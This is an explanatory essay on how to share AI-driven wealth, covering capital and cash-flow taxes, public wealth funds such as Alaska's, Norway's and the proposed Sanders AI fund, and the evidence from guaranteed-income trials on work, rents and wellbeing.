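A tax on the return to saving compounds over time. At a 5 percent return, $100 grows to $163 in ten years. If the government takes a quarter of the return each year, it grows to $145, which is 11 percent less. At a 30 percent return, the same tax leaves savers with 45 percent less after ten years. The more productive AI makes capital, the sooner a tax on its returns becomes a heavy tax on future consumption.

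In the mid-1980s, the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd independently used arguments of this kind to conclude that the best long-run tax on capital income is zero. In Judd's model, this holds even if the government cares only about workers, who own no capital, because the tax reduces investment, which eventually lowers wages.

Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning showed in 2020 that the conclusion doesn't follow from the models that produced it. In Judd's model, if owners are reluctant to let their consumption vary over time, they save more now when they expect high taxes later, and the best long-run tax is positive and substantial. If they are more flexible, the best rate falls to zero, but possibly only after centuries of high taxes. In Chamley's model, the best rate may stay forever at the highest level allowed.

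Their correction removes the general case for a zero tax, but it doesn't make capital taxes harmless. In the simple growth formula used earlier, growth equals sA − δ, so a tax slows growth if it lowers the share of output invested, s. Suppose capital produces its own value every year (A = 1), 5 percent of it wears out, and owners receive 90 percent of income and invest five ninths of what they have after tax. If everyone else spends all their income, including the dividend, the tax rate has these effects:

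| Tax on capital income | Share of output invested | Growth per year | Total dividend in first year | After ten years | After twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 45 percent | 40 percent | 9 | 260 | 7,530 |
| 25 percent | 37.5 percent | 32.5 percent | 22.5 | 375 | 6,260 |
| 50 percent | 25 percent | 20 percent | 45 | 279 | 1,725 |

*Dividends are in units where output in the first year is 100.*

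The 50 percent rate pays the largest dividend at first, the 25 percent rate pays the largest after ten years, and the 10 percent rate does after twenty. People who need the money soon should therefore prefer a higher rate than people who can wait. The example probably overstates the damage, because some recipients would save part of a large dividend. The government could also use part of the revenue to buy shares for the public.

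In *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, Caballero (2026) presents a model in which owners' saving sustains the machines built during an AI boom. He assumes that workers spend all their pay, while owners value wealth for its own sake and accept lower returns as they get richer. AI shifts income to owners, who save more, and interest rates eventually fall far enough for the economy to sustain a much larger stock of capital. A period of overvalued shares can push the economy into this state, and the machines remain after share prices fall if investors have built enough of them by then.

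The model has no taxes, but one can add a tax to its equations. If workers receive and spend the revenue, owners need a higher return before tax to hold the same capital. With Caballero's illustrative numbers, a tax above about 7 percent on owners' net income eliminates the high-capital state. He did not choose those numbers to match a real economy, so the 7 percent is not a guide to actual tax rates. The result does suggest that a tax could do more than slow a boom slightly, and that the risk is greatest while there are still few machines.

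Taxing only economic rent would avoid most of this harm. Korinek and Lockwood describe a cash-flow tax, under which a company deducts the full cost of a machine immediately but cannot deduct interest. For example, a company might consider buying a robot that costs $50,000. If the robot's lifetime earnings, discounted at a normal rate of return, are worth exactly $50,000 today, a 50 percent tax takes $25,000 of the earnings and gives back $25,000 through the deduction, so the tax doesn't change the decision to buy. If the earnings are worth $400,000, the company pays a net $175,000 in tax and still gains $175,000.

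A cash-flow tax also requires the government to refund companies that make losses, which is hard to do in practice. A very high profit may be the reward for a risky bet that could have failed, and taxing that reward discourages investment. The larger difficulty is that there may be little rent to tax. If competing companies can build more robots at a steady cost, most capital income will be normal returns, and a cash-flow tax will raise little. To raise more, a government would have to accept some loss of growth or create rent by capping the number of machines, as Plan A does with its permits.

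### Capital that moves

Suppose capital earns 10 percent everywhere, and one country taxes that return at 25 percent while its neighbour taxes it at 10 percent. Investors keep 7.5 percent in the first and 9 percent in the second, so they build in the neighbour until machines are scarce enough in the high-tax country to earn 12 percent before tax, or 9 percent after it. With fewer machines, the high-tax country produces less. Although investors legally owe the tax, people who cannot leave then bear part of it through lower wages and land rents.

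AI companies can also avoid tax by assigning their software and other intellectual property, which make up much of their value, to a subsidiary in a tax haven. Growiec and colleagues expect this to be the norm without international cooperation. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinationals, but the US, where most leading AI companies are based, has not adopted the rules.

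A California ballot measure proposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of residents worth over $1 billion. Opponents warned that billionaires would leave and take their income tax payments with them. According to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), 52 percent of voters rejected the measure in November, and a narrow majority banned future state taxes on financial assets. The same voters extended a higher income tax on people earning over $371,000, and voters in Washington and Colorado approved higher taxes on incomes over $1 million.

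Nobody knows how much wealth the tax would have driven away. Lichtenberg mentions estimates that over $1 trillion had already left California before the vote, without saying who made them. Dynan and colleagues cite economists who calculate that a permanent wealth tax could raise substantial revenue for the state even after some billionaires left. A federal tax would be much harder to escape than California's, because the US taxes its citizens wherever they live.

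Governments can give companies less reason to move by taxing things where they are or where people buy them. A land tax applies to a data centre's site no matter who owns it, and a consumption tax applies to AI services sold in the country even if the servers are abroad. Existing data centres and robot factories are hard to move, so a surprise tax on them would raise money without driving them out. But investors would then expect the same tax on new ones when deciding where to build. This matters because an economy that doubles every year or two will soon have more new machines than old ones.

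## Paying a dividend from publicly owned shares

A government that owns shares in companies receives part of their profits without having to tax them. A public wealth fund holds the shares, votes them or lets others vote them, and pays out part of the returns.

Norway and Alaska bought shares with oil revenue. A government without such a windfall could buy shares with taxes or borrowed money, demand them from companies as a tax, accept them as a gift, or ask for them in exchange for something companies need. How it gets the shares affects the dividend. If a government borrows at 4 percent to buy shares that return 7 percent, it can pay out only the 3 percent difference, and taxpayers cover the loss if the shares fall.

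### How much a fund can pay out

A fund that earns a return of 8 percent and pays out 5 percent grows by 3 percent a year. It keeps its size relative to the economy only if the economy grows no faster than that. In general, the highest payout that lets a fund keep pace is:

payout = return − growth of the economy

Many funds pay out around 5 percent a year. Whether they can afford this in a boom depends on what their shares earn.

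| Growth of the economy | Return on the fund | Payout that keeps pace | Fund relative to the economy after ten years of 5 percent payouts | A $1,000 payment after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 8 percent | 5 percent | Unchanged | $1,344 |
| 15 percent | 8 percent | None | 33 percent of its starting size | $1,344 |
| 15 percent | 15 percent | None | 64 percent | $2,594 |
| 15 percent | 20 percent | 5 percent | Unchanged | $4,046 |

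If the economy grows 15 percent a year and the fund returns 8 percent, the payment still rises every year but falls far behind output, which quadruples in a decade. These rates are close to Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030. Even if the fund paid out nothing, it would need new shares worth 7 percent of its value every year to keep pace with output.

Returns could also be much higher than growth. In the earlier example of fast-reproducing robots, each machine produces its own value every year, but output grows by only 15 percent. If owners receive 90 percent of income, they earn 85 percent a year after wear. A fund that had bought machines at cost could pay out 70 percent of its value every year and still grow as fast as output. So a payout fixed by law at 5 percent could be too high in one boom and much too low in another.

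### Alaska and Norway

Alaska puts at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into its Permanent Fund, which now holds over $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident. Each year the state withdraws about 5 percent of the fund's value, averaged over several years. That comes to roughly $6,000 per resident, which the legislature divides between cash dividends and public services. Residents received $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The fund's average value changes slowly, so most of these swings came from the legislature's decisions.

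Norway's fund dates from 1990 and also invests oil revenue. According to Prospect, it manages well over $2 trillion, more than $390,000 per citizen, and owns over 2 percent of all European shares. The government spends the money on public services rather than paying it directly to citizens. Its guideline is to spend about 3 percent of the fund each year, or about $11,700 per citizen, which matches the return it expects after inflation.

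3 percent is slightly more than the payout rule allows. Spending the whole real return preserves the fund's purchasing power but lets the fund shrink relative to a growing economy. Norway's fund has avoided this so far because it still receives oil money and its shares have returned more than expected.

Norway's fund invests only abroad, so politicians can't use it to rescue a factory in their district. It also can't take over a company, because it may not hold more than 10 percent of a company's voting shares.

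### A compulsory half

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a far more powerful fund. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the US Senate in June 2026, would tax AI companies with yearly receipts above $200 million and collect the tax in shares. Each company would issue enough new shares to give the fund half of the total, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. The company would pay no cash, but its existing owners' stake would be halved.

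The bill would also apply this tax to shares that a company issued later, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. Suppose the fund holds half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company wants to raise $10 billion from new investors. It has to give the fund as many shares as it sells. The company is then worth $110 billion, of which the fund has $55 billion, the new investors have $10 billion, and the other owners have $45 billion, down from $50 billion. In effect, the fund takes half of every dollar raised by selling shares. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, or to build less.

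A company with other businesses would have to separate its AI business within 90 days, and the tax would then apply only to the AI business. The separation would cut AI businesses off from the search, advertising and software profits that now pay for many data centres, so they would need more outside money just as raising it became more expensive.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Columbia Gorge News puts the amount at $1,045. But the $7 trillion may be too high. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* values Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.7 trillion together, and a 5 percent payout on half of that would be only about $575 a person. The $7 trillion must therefore include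 other companies, such as chipmakers, and may include businesses that would stay outside the fund after the separation.

The fund could also struggle to find the cash. The US Senate bill authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, but bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares. The money would have to come mainly from the companies' dividends. To give the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion, because private shareholders would receive the same amount per share. AI companies currently put most of their money into growth. If they distributed 0.5 percent of their value a year, the fund could pay each person about $104.

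Congress would also decide each year how much to pay in cash and how much to spend on health care, education, housing and the environment, much as Alaska's legislature does. Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

### Gifts, exchanges and insurance

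OpenAI has proposed a milder version. Its policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which it calls "intentionally early and exploratory", includes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in AI companies and the broader economy.

The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that OpenAI was in early talks in July about giving the government a stake. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants other AI companies to do the same. The Fulcrum calculates that 5 percent stakes in OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta would together be worth around $800 billion. According to the blog post *Wind of Change*, President Trump confirmed the talks and suggested that xAI might contribute too.

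Alex Bores's AI dividend would combine shares in leading AI companies with a token tax and tax changes that make it less attractive to invest in AI "when it leads to less work". Axios gives no dollar amount. The payments would begin only if AI displaced many American workers, and Bores compares them to fire insurance. As with fire insurance, the government would need to get the shares early. If it waited until AI was replacing workers, investors would probably have bid up the price already.

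*A Piece of the Machine*, by the Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026), proposes a National AI Dividend Fund for Britain that would receive a share of companies' gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help create them. A grid connection is one such asset. Another 315 British data-centre projects had applied for one by July, and companies such as Microsoft were getting connection dates as late as 2033. An earlier date is worth a lot to a company, so the government could charge for it in shares. This resembles a permit auction, except that the public's income would depend on how well the company did afterwards.

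Leaders of two companies announced gifts in October. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. A tenfold rise would allow the fund up to 15 percent of the company if each 50 percent is measured from the previous step, or up to 41 percent if it is measured from the baseline.

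Anthropic's proposed public benefit fund would be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so citizens would have no votes and no legal right to payments. The fund could give money to charities or directly to particular groups, and Anthropic mentions helping workers harmed by AI as one possible cause. A week after the announcement, the recipients and governance were still undecided and stockholders had not yet approved the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

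Elon Musk responded within hours by promising one share of SpaceX, which also owns his AI business, to "every kid in America" in 2027, ABC News' *Musk pledges a share of his SpaceX company to 'every kid'* (2026) reports. He called it "the first of many", but Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Pledges SpaceX Share To Every Child In America Next Year* reports that he gave few details about who would qualify or how they would receive the shares. Giving one share to each of the roughly 73 million children in the US would cost about $7.3 billion for every $100 of SpaceX's share price.

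### What the proposals would pay

US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, or about $75,000 per worker. The table compares the payments with this figure. It assumes that the US has 335 million people, that OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth $1 trillion, and that shares pay 5 percent a year unless the table lists another rate.

| Source of the payment | Value of the shares | Dollars per person a year | Compared with average US pay |
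|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $1,045 | 1.4 percent |
| Sanders's fund, if companies distribute 0.5 percent | $7 trillion | $104 | 0.1 percent |
| Six companies give 5 percent each | $800 billion | $119 | 0.2 percent |
| OpenAI alone gives 5 percent | $50 billion | $7.50 | 0.01 percent |
| Anthropic's fund, if it paid everyone | $50 billion | $7.50 | 0.01 percent |
| Musk's pledge | One share per child | $5 per child for each $100 of share price | Under 0.01 percent |
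| Alaska's fund in 2025 | $89 billion | $1,000 | 1.3 percent |
| Norway's fund, spent on public services | Over $2 trillion | $11,700 | 16 percent |

Bores's and Byrne's plans are left out because neither includes an amount. At today's share prices, none of the American proposals would pay nearly enough to replace a lost salary. To pay everyone $15,000 a year, roughly a poverty-line income, a fund would need about $100 trillion, or 14 times as much as Sanders's fund.

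Explosive growth could close much of that gap. If output rose tenfold and Sanders's fund stayed the same size relative to the economy, the fund would pay about $10,450 a person. But share prices already reflect what investors expect from AI. The fund would keep pace with a boom only if its companies did as well as the economy or the government kept adding shares.

### Ownership instead of cash

Trammell and Ho connect the extra control that shares give people to a common worry that a basic income won't last. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because the economy needed educated urban workers, who could organise and strike. People whose work nobody needs would lose that leverage, and owning shares could replace some of it.

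Trammell and Ho also give a reason to doubt this argument. Rich countries already make large payments to elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value, so people can keep receiving an income without bargaining power. Shares depend on the state too, because courts enforce the owners' rights. A government determined to stop paying a dividend might also be willing to seize shares or change company law.

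Universal basic capital would protect people better against smaller cuts. In 2025, Alaska's legislature gave residents about a sixth of what the state could withdraw from the fund. If residents had held the same shares in their own accounts, the legislature would have needed a new tax to take the other five sixths. Vice President JD Vance has also said he prefers giving people a stake, which he calls "pre-distribution", to giving them cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

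If the government divided $7 trillion of shares equally among 335 million people, each person would get about $20,900 worth. Shareholders would have little reason to study a vote, because one person's shares would almost never change the outcome. Compared with a state fund that cast all the votes together, individual shares would give people a more secure income but less influence over companies.

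Later generations would also do better under a state fund, because a child becomes a part-owner at birth. Shares given to individuals pass to their heirs, so unequal ownership would gradually return unless the state kept making new grants. Giving $20,900 to each of the roughly 3.6 million babies born each year would cost $75 billion, about a fifth of what Sanders's fund is supposed to pay out.

The other difficulty is that people might sell their shares. If shares grew by 15 percent a year after payouts, someone who sold the $20,900 stake at the start would give up shares that would be worth about $84,600 ten years later. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would stop people from using their savings when they lost a job. A partial ban might work better, for example one that let people sell a twentieth of their shares each year.

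### Taking half of a company

The Fifth Amendment to the US constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. *Wind of Change* argues that a forced transfer of half a company's shares would violate it. Sanders has written the transfer as a tax, and taxes normally require no compensation, but courts would have to decide whether it counts as one. They might also treat it as a direct tax on property, which the constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

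Compensating the owners would use up most of the dividend. If the government borrowed $7 trillion at 4 percent to pay them, interest would cost $280 billion a year. That would leave $70 billion of the $350 billion payout, or $209 a person. Gifts and exchanges like Byrne's avoid this problem because companies agree to them.

Sanders's moral case is that AI companies took the work of millions of people without permission or payment. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he calls this body of knowledge a public resource "far more valuable than oil". This is a good argument for some payment by companies that trained models on other people's writing, but a weaker one for taking half of companies that make chips, robots or data-centre equipment, which the bill also covers. It also gives no reason for the public's share to be half instead of a tenth.

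The comparison with oil also has limits. Norway and Alaska owned much of the oil before anyone drilled for it, so they were selling public property. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) argues that AI companies are too different from the oil industry for the same kind of fund to work.

### Who would vote the shares

Sanders would give the fund's votes to a seven-member commission, whom the president would nominate and the Senate would confirm. No more than four members could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for serious failings. But every nominee would have to come from a list drawn up by the Senate majority leader or the Speaker of the House. If one party held the presidency and both chambers, it could choose all seven members, including the three from outside the party.

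The commission would appoint as many directors to each company's board as its shares allowed. These directors could put worker welfare, public safety, competition and the environment ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for it. With half the votes, the commission could block a dangerous decision but not force through its own. This might be useful for safety, but it could also leave a company deadlocked.

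The Hoover Institution contrasts Sanders's fund with Canada's pension fund, which invests contributions from workers and employers. A pension manager has to earn enough to pay pensions, so members can judge the manager's performance. A commission with several goals could explain a poor return by citing another goal. The Wilson Center's *Building a US Sovereign Fund* argues that a fund's design should depend on its purpose. A fund meant to provide income should hold many companies and mostly leave them alone, as Norway's does, while one meant to control AI should hold large stakes in a few. Sanders wants his fund to do both, and the two aims conflict whenever a safer decision costs money.

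### Profiting from the companies one regulates

A government that owns AI companies might hesitate to regulate them. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* warns that it would be tempted to remove regulations and suppress competition. If Nvidia's value rose from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's stake would double in value, so its managers might promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. The essay does not oppose public shares outright but favors other policies. Prospect suggests that Altman may regard a 5 percent public stake as a bargain if it protects OpenAI from strict rules.

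The federal government already takes 21 cents of each dollar of taxable profit through the corporate tax. A 5 percent stake would raise its share to about 25 cents, and a 50 percent stake to over 60. A small stake therefore adds little to the government's existing incentive, though a falling share price is more visible than a slow loss of tax revenue, especially to voters who live partly on the dividend.

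Critics of public stakes cite Norway, which promotes clean energy at home but still issues licences to drill in the Arctic. That conflict of interest comes from Norway's oil revenue and its stake in oil production. Its wealth fund makes the country less dependent on oil by investing that revenue in thousands of foreign companies. An American fund could likewise sell some of its AI shares and buy shares in other companies, but the ban on payments that require selling shares would leave Sanders's fund much less room to do so.

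### A bad time to buy, or the wrong companies

AI shares may be overpriced. Fortune (2026) asks what would happen to a public fund if the companies proved unprofitable and their shares fell. Prospect points out that Nvidia invested $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to spend the money on Nvidia's chips, so it is hard to tell how much of the boom is real demand. The Magnificent Seven, the largest US technology companies, have grown from just over a fifth of the S&P 500's value in 2022 to about a third.

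The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders replies that the companies would bear any losses, not the government. The government would lose no money of its own, since it would have paid nothing for the shares, but if their value halved, the $1,045 payment would fall to about $520. The bill would base each year's payout on the average value in that year alone, so a crash would quickly reduce payments. Alaska averages over a longer period, which gives households more time to adjust.

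A crash in AI shares might matter less than it seems, because if it happened when AI disappointed, most people would still have their jobs. The shares are useful to workers as insurance because they should rise if AI replaces people. They would fail as insurance if AI replaced people without making its developers rich, as in Growiec and colleagues' model, where the income goes to owners of physical machines instead.

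Sanders's definition covers more than software developers, and a new company would enter the fund once its receipts passed $200 million. The fund would therefore include successful new American companies without anyone having to predict which ones would succeed, but it would miss most foreign companies, landowners and ordinary power producers. OpenAI's proposed fund would hold a wider range of assets. A fund made up of gifts from today's AI developers would be much riskier, because the donors could lose their lead to a competitor that had given the public nothing.

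## What regular cash payments do and how the alternatives compare

Whether it is funded by permits, taxes or shares, a dividend raises incomes, but it will also lead some recipients to work less and some landlords to charge more. Cash doesn't directly replace the daily routine that people lose along with their jobs, or the sense of being useful that they often lose too.

### A thousand dollars a month

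The most detailed recent evidence comes from a trial in Texas and Illinois by OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40. Before the trial, 58 percent of them had jobs, according to Pathways to Work, a US government database of employment research. Their household incomes averaged $29,900, so the larger payment raised income by about 40 percent.

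The larger payment lowered the share of people working or looking for work by 3.9 percentage points, and recipients worked one to two hours less a week. Their partners reduced work by about as much. For each dollar received, the household's other income fell by about 29 cents. A household that got $11,400 a year more than the comparison group therefore had about $8,100 more in total income.

Recipients spent most of the extra free time on leisure. Using phone diaries, Vivalt and colleagues ruled out even small changes in time spent on childcare, exercise or job search. Recipients' spells without work were 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's average of 7.8 months, but the longer searches did not lead to better jobs. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but no more likely to start one.

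Recipients saved little and spent most of the money on everyday goods and services. Their wellbeing improved in the first year, then returned to the comparison group's level. *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), a companion study by Sarah Miller and colleagues, found the same temporary improvement in stress. Recipients used more medical care, but neither surveys nor blood tests showed an improvement in their physical health.

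Results from smaller pilots look more favourable. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, count at least 122 US pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised trials with published results on employment, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points on average. But only four of these trials paid 500 people or more. In a trial with 100 recipients and a control group of 100, half of them employed, chance alone typically moves the result by about 7 points either way.

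*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), from the advocacy group Economic Security Project, reviewed over 40 pilots and found that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 percent of them. It combines randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. A rise during a pilot isn't good evidence by itself that the cash caused it. In the OpenResearch trial, earnings rose both for recipients and for the comparison group, but the cash made recipients' earnings rise less.

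### Payments to whole populations

Three programmes outside the usual pilots paid nearly everyone in a place, which brings them closer to a dividend.

| Programme | Who received it | Amount | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, since 1982 | Nearly all residents | Usually $1,000 to $2,000 a year | No change in employment; part-time work up 1.8 percentage points |
| Iran, from 2010 | Nearly the whole population | About $45 a month per person at first | No overall fall in hours or participation |
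| Kenya, twelve-year payments | Every adult in 44 villages | About $0.75 a day | No overall fall after two years; some moved from wage jobs to their own businesses |

In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2018), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had similar employment before Alaska's dividend began. They suggest that residents' extra spending created enough work to offset any tendency to work less. A trial that pays only a few people in each town cannot detect this effect.

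Iran's payments were much larger relative to income. *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018) puts them at 29 percent of the median household's income. But the government introduced them when it cut energy subsidies, so families also had to pay more for fuel and bread. It then left the amount unchanged while prices rose, and the payment lost most of its value within a decade, whereas a dividend tied to national income would have kept up with prices.

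The Kenyan payments come from the charity GiveDirectly. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, in *Universal Basic Income* (2023), compared the 44 villages with others that received two years of payments, a lump sum of about $500, or nothing. Villages that got the lump sum or the twelve-year promise gained more businesses than those that got two years of payments. People who expect the money to continue can apparently afford to invest some of it.

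None of these programmes resembles a dividend that replaces wages. Even $12,000 a year is only 16 percent of average US pay, and few recipients had lost their jobs to automation. Hardly anyone would give up a career for three years of such payments, but some might for larger payments that lasted a lifetime. In the OpenResearch trial, each dollar reduced the recipient's own earnings by 16 cents. At that rate, Plan A's first dividend of $45,000 would lower a worker's earnings by $7,200, about a tenth of average pay, and the true response could be larger.

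If a dividend led people to work less, the loss of output would depend on how much the economy still relied on human labour. When labour receives 60 percent of income, 5 percent less work reduces output by about 3 percent. When labour receives 5 percent, the loss is 0.25 percent, which an economy growing at 30 percent a year would make up in four days. A large dividend would therefore reduce output most if it started early, while most production still needed workers.

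### When a dividend raises prices

In *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment*, Bandoch and Corinth (2026) warn Democrats in Congress against a basic income for both reasons. Whether it raises the overall price level depends first on how the government pays for it. Creating new money is likely to raise prices, while taxing owners mostly moves spending from them to everyone else. The tax-funded version can still push up consumer prices if the owners would have saved the money, although a central bank can respond by raising interest rates.

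The price of a good depends on how easily producers can make more of it. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), Dennis Egger and colleagues studied one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. At their peak, the payments amounted to over 15 percent of the local economy, but prices rose by only about 0.1 percent on average, probably because shops and workshops had spare capacity. Robots could likewise meet much of the new demand for furniture or clothes, unless a cap like Plan A's limited how many could work.

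Land is different. Suppose every household in a city has an income of $40,000 and spends 30 percent of it, or $12,000, on rent. Owners elsewhere then pay for a dividend of $10,000 per household. If households keep spending 30 percent of their income on rent, total spending on housing rises by a quarter. The rent for a given home becomes:

new rent = old rent × 1.25^(1 / (1 + e))

where e is the percentage by which the supply of housing grows when rents rise by 1 percent.

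| Housing supply | e | New rent for the same home | Share of the dividend that goes to higher rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | $15,000 | 30 percent |
| Slow to grow | 1 | $13,400 | 14 percent |
| Quick to grow | 4 | $12,550 | 5 percent |

If the housing supply is fixed, households stay in the same homes and landlords collect $3,000 of each $10,000 dividend. The government could recover this money with a land tax. If it taxed away the whole increase in rents and added the revenue to the dividend, the dividend would rise to about $14,300 and rents to about $16,300. Each household would have $38,000 left after rent, $10,000 more than before the dividend.

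The OpenResearch trial could not have detected such an effect, because 1,000 recipients are too few to change rents across two states. The example may also overstate the problem for an automated economy. People now pay high rents in some cities to be near jobs, and a dividend would let those without jobs live elsewhere. But popular locations would still go to the highest bidders however large the dividend, and so would anything else that people value because few others can have it.

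### Losing work as well as wages

In a US poll, 67 percent of respondents agreed that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Chan, Bales and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) cite the poll in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, which reviews research on people who already live without ordinary employment.

The evidence on unemployment is the most worrying. Even in Denmark, which has a strong welfare system, workers who lost their jobs in plant closures had a death rate 79 percent higher that year and still 11 percent higher twenty years later. Unemployed people are also less satisfied with their lives, and lost income explains only part of the gap. But their day-to-day mood is often no worse than that of workers, because many people do not enjoy their jobs and the unemployed have more leisure time.

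The social psychologist Marie Jahoda attributed the harm of unemployment to the loss of five things that work provides besides pay: daily structure, contact with others, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. David Fryer, another psychologist, thought lack of money mattered more, because it stops people from planning their lives. A study of unemployed Australians found some support for both views. Financial strain was the best predictor of low wellbeing, but a lack of status, daily structure or shared purpose also predicted it. This suggests that a dividend would help with the largest problem and leave others unsolved, although the study surveyed people only once and so cannot establish causes.

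Retirees usually do well. More than 90 percent of those in large US surveys are satisfied with their lives, and in one study about 70 percent had little change in wellbeing when they retired. But retirement seems to speed up the decline of memory and other mental abilities, and retirees who feel forced out of work, 20 to 30 percent of the total, fare much more like the unemployed.

A social expectation to work may explain part of the difference. Chan and colleagues report that unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age, even if neither their income nor their daily routine changes. If most people stopped working, people might feel less ashamed of not having a job. The early years would be harder, because some people would lose their jobs while their neighbours kept theirs.

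Most people who could afford to stop working do not. In several US and Swedish studies, 85 to 89 percent of lottery winners kept working, including in a US study where the average prize was $7.2 million. Many Swedish winners used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave or work shorter hours. But lottery winners could choose to keep their jobs, and a dividend would not give that choice to someone whose job no longer exists.

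People can find purpose outside paid work. In studies of older adults, the benefits of volunteering appear at about one hour a week and grow little beyond two, though some of the apparent benefit may be because healthier people volunteer more. Matt Bruenig, who writes about welfare policy, sees little need for panic about AI unemployment. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026), he argues that rich countries already know how to provide for people without jobs, and that more productive technology makes this easier. At any given time, most Americans have no job, because they are children, retired, caring for someone or otherwise out of work. This is a strong argument about income but a weaker one about purpose, because most of these people expect to work later or can look back on a career.

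Chan and colleagues call purely material measures such as a basic income "valuable but highly insufficient". They recommend giving people some choice about when they stop working and funding activities that could take the place of work.

### Guaranteed jobs, wage insurance, services and shorter hours

Each of the main alternatives addresses a problem that a dividend handles badly, but most of them depend on people having enough useful work to do.

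| Policy | Who benefits | What it provides | Main weakness if machines do most work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | Everyone | Cash | Doesn't replace routine or status |
| Job guarantee | Anyone willing to take the job | Pay, routine and perhaps status | The state has to invent ever more jobs |
| Wage insurance | People who move to a lower-paid job | Part of the lost wage | Pays nothing to people who find no job |
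| Public services | People who use them | Health care, schooling, transport or housing | Leaves less choice than cash |
| Shorter hours | People whose skills are still in demand | A share of the remaining work | Pay falls with hours |

**Job guarantees** have the best evidence of giving people a sense of purpose. In an Austrian trial, the town of Gramatneusiedl offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants gained income, daily structure, social contact and a sense of shared purpose. The town includes Marienthal, where Jahoda studied mass unemployment in the 1930s. During the Great Depression, the Civilian Conservation Corps put young American men to work on forests and parks. Research that Chan and colleagues cite found that the program added about a year to participants' lives and 4.6 percent to their lifetime earnings.

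Guaranteed jobs can also draw people away from other work. In the Gulf states, many young citizens have waited for a comfortable government job rather than take a private-sector one. Guaranteed jobs would also make people feel less useful if they knew a robot could do the work better for less money. This would matter least in work where people want human company, such as visiting the elderly or coaching children.

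**Wage insurance** suits milder disruption. If someone loses a $60,000 job and takes one at $40,000, a scheme that covers half the difference pays $10,000 a year for a fixed period. The payment encourages people to accept a new job quickly. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, 2024) found that eligibility for a US scheme for older workers displaced by foreign trade led people back to work sooner and raised their total earnings over the following years. Wage insurance would not help a translator if no employer wanted translators or anyone with similar skills.

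**Public services** can protect people from the price rises that cash may cause. If a city pays tenants another $10,000, landlords may take part of it by raising rents, whereas building homes increases the supply. But a family that already has a good home would rather have the money. Trammell and Ho compare this choice to the old debate about giving poor people cash or food stamps, and note that few proposals for sharing AI wealth would restrict people to necessities.

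**Shorter hours** spread the remaining work over more people. If employers needed 20 percent less labour, everyone could work four days instead of five. If they needed 90 percent less, a 40-hour week would shrink to four hours. Even that might preserve some of the benefits of having a job, since Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) found in British survey data that up to eight hours of paid work a week was enough to bring the mental health gains of employment. But at an unchanged hourly wage, someone working four hours a week would earn a tenth of a full-time salary and still need a dividend. Skills also limit how much work can be shared, because an unemployed bookkeeper can't cover the day a surgeon gives up.

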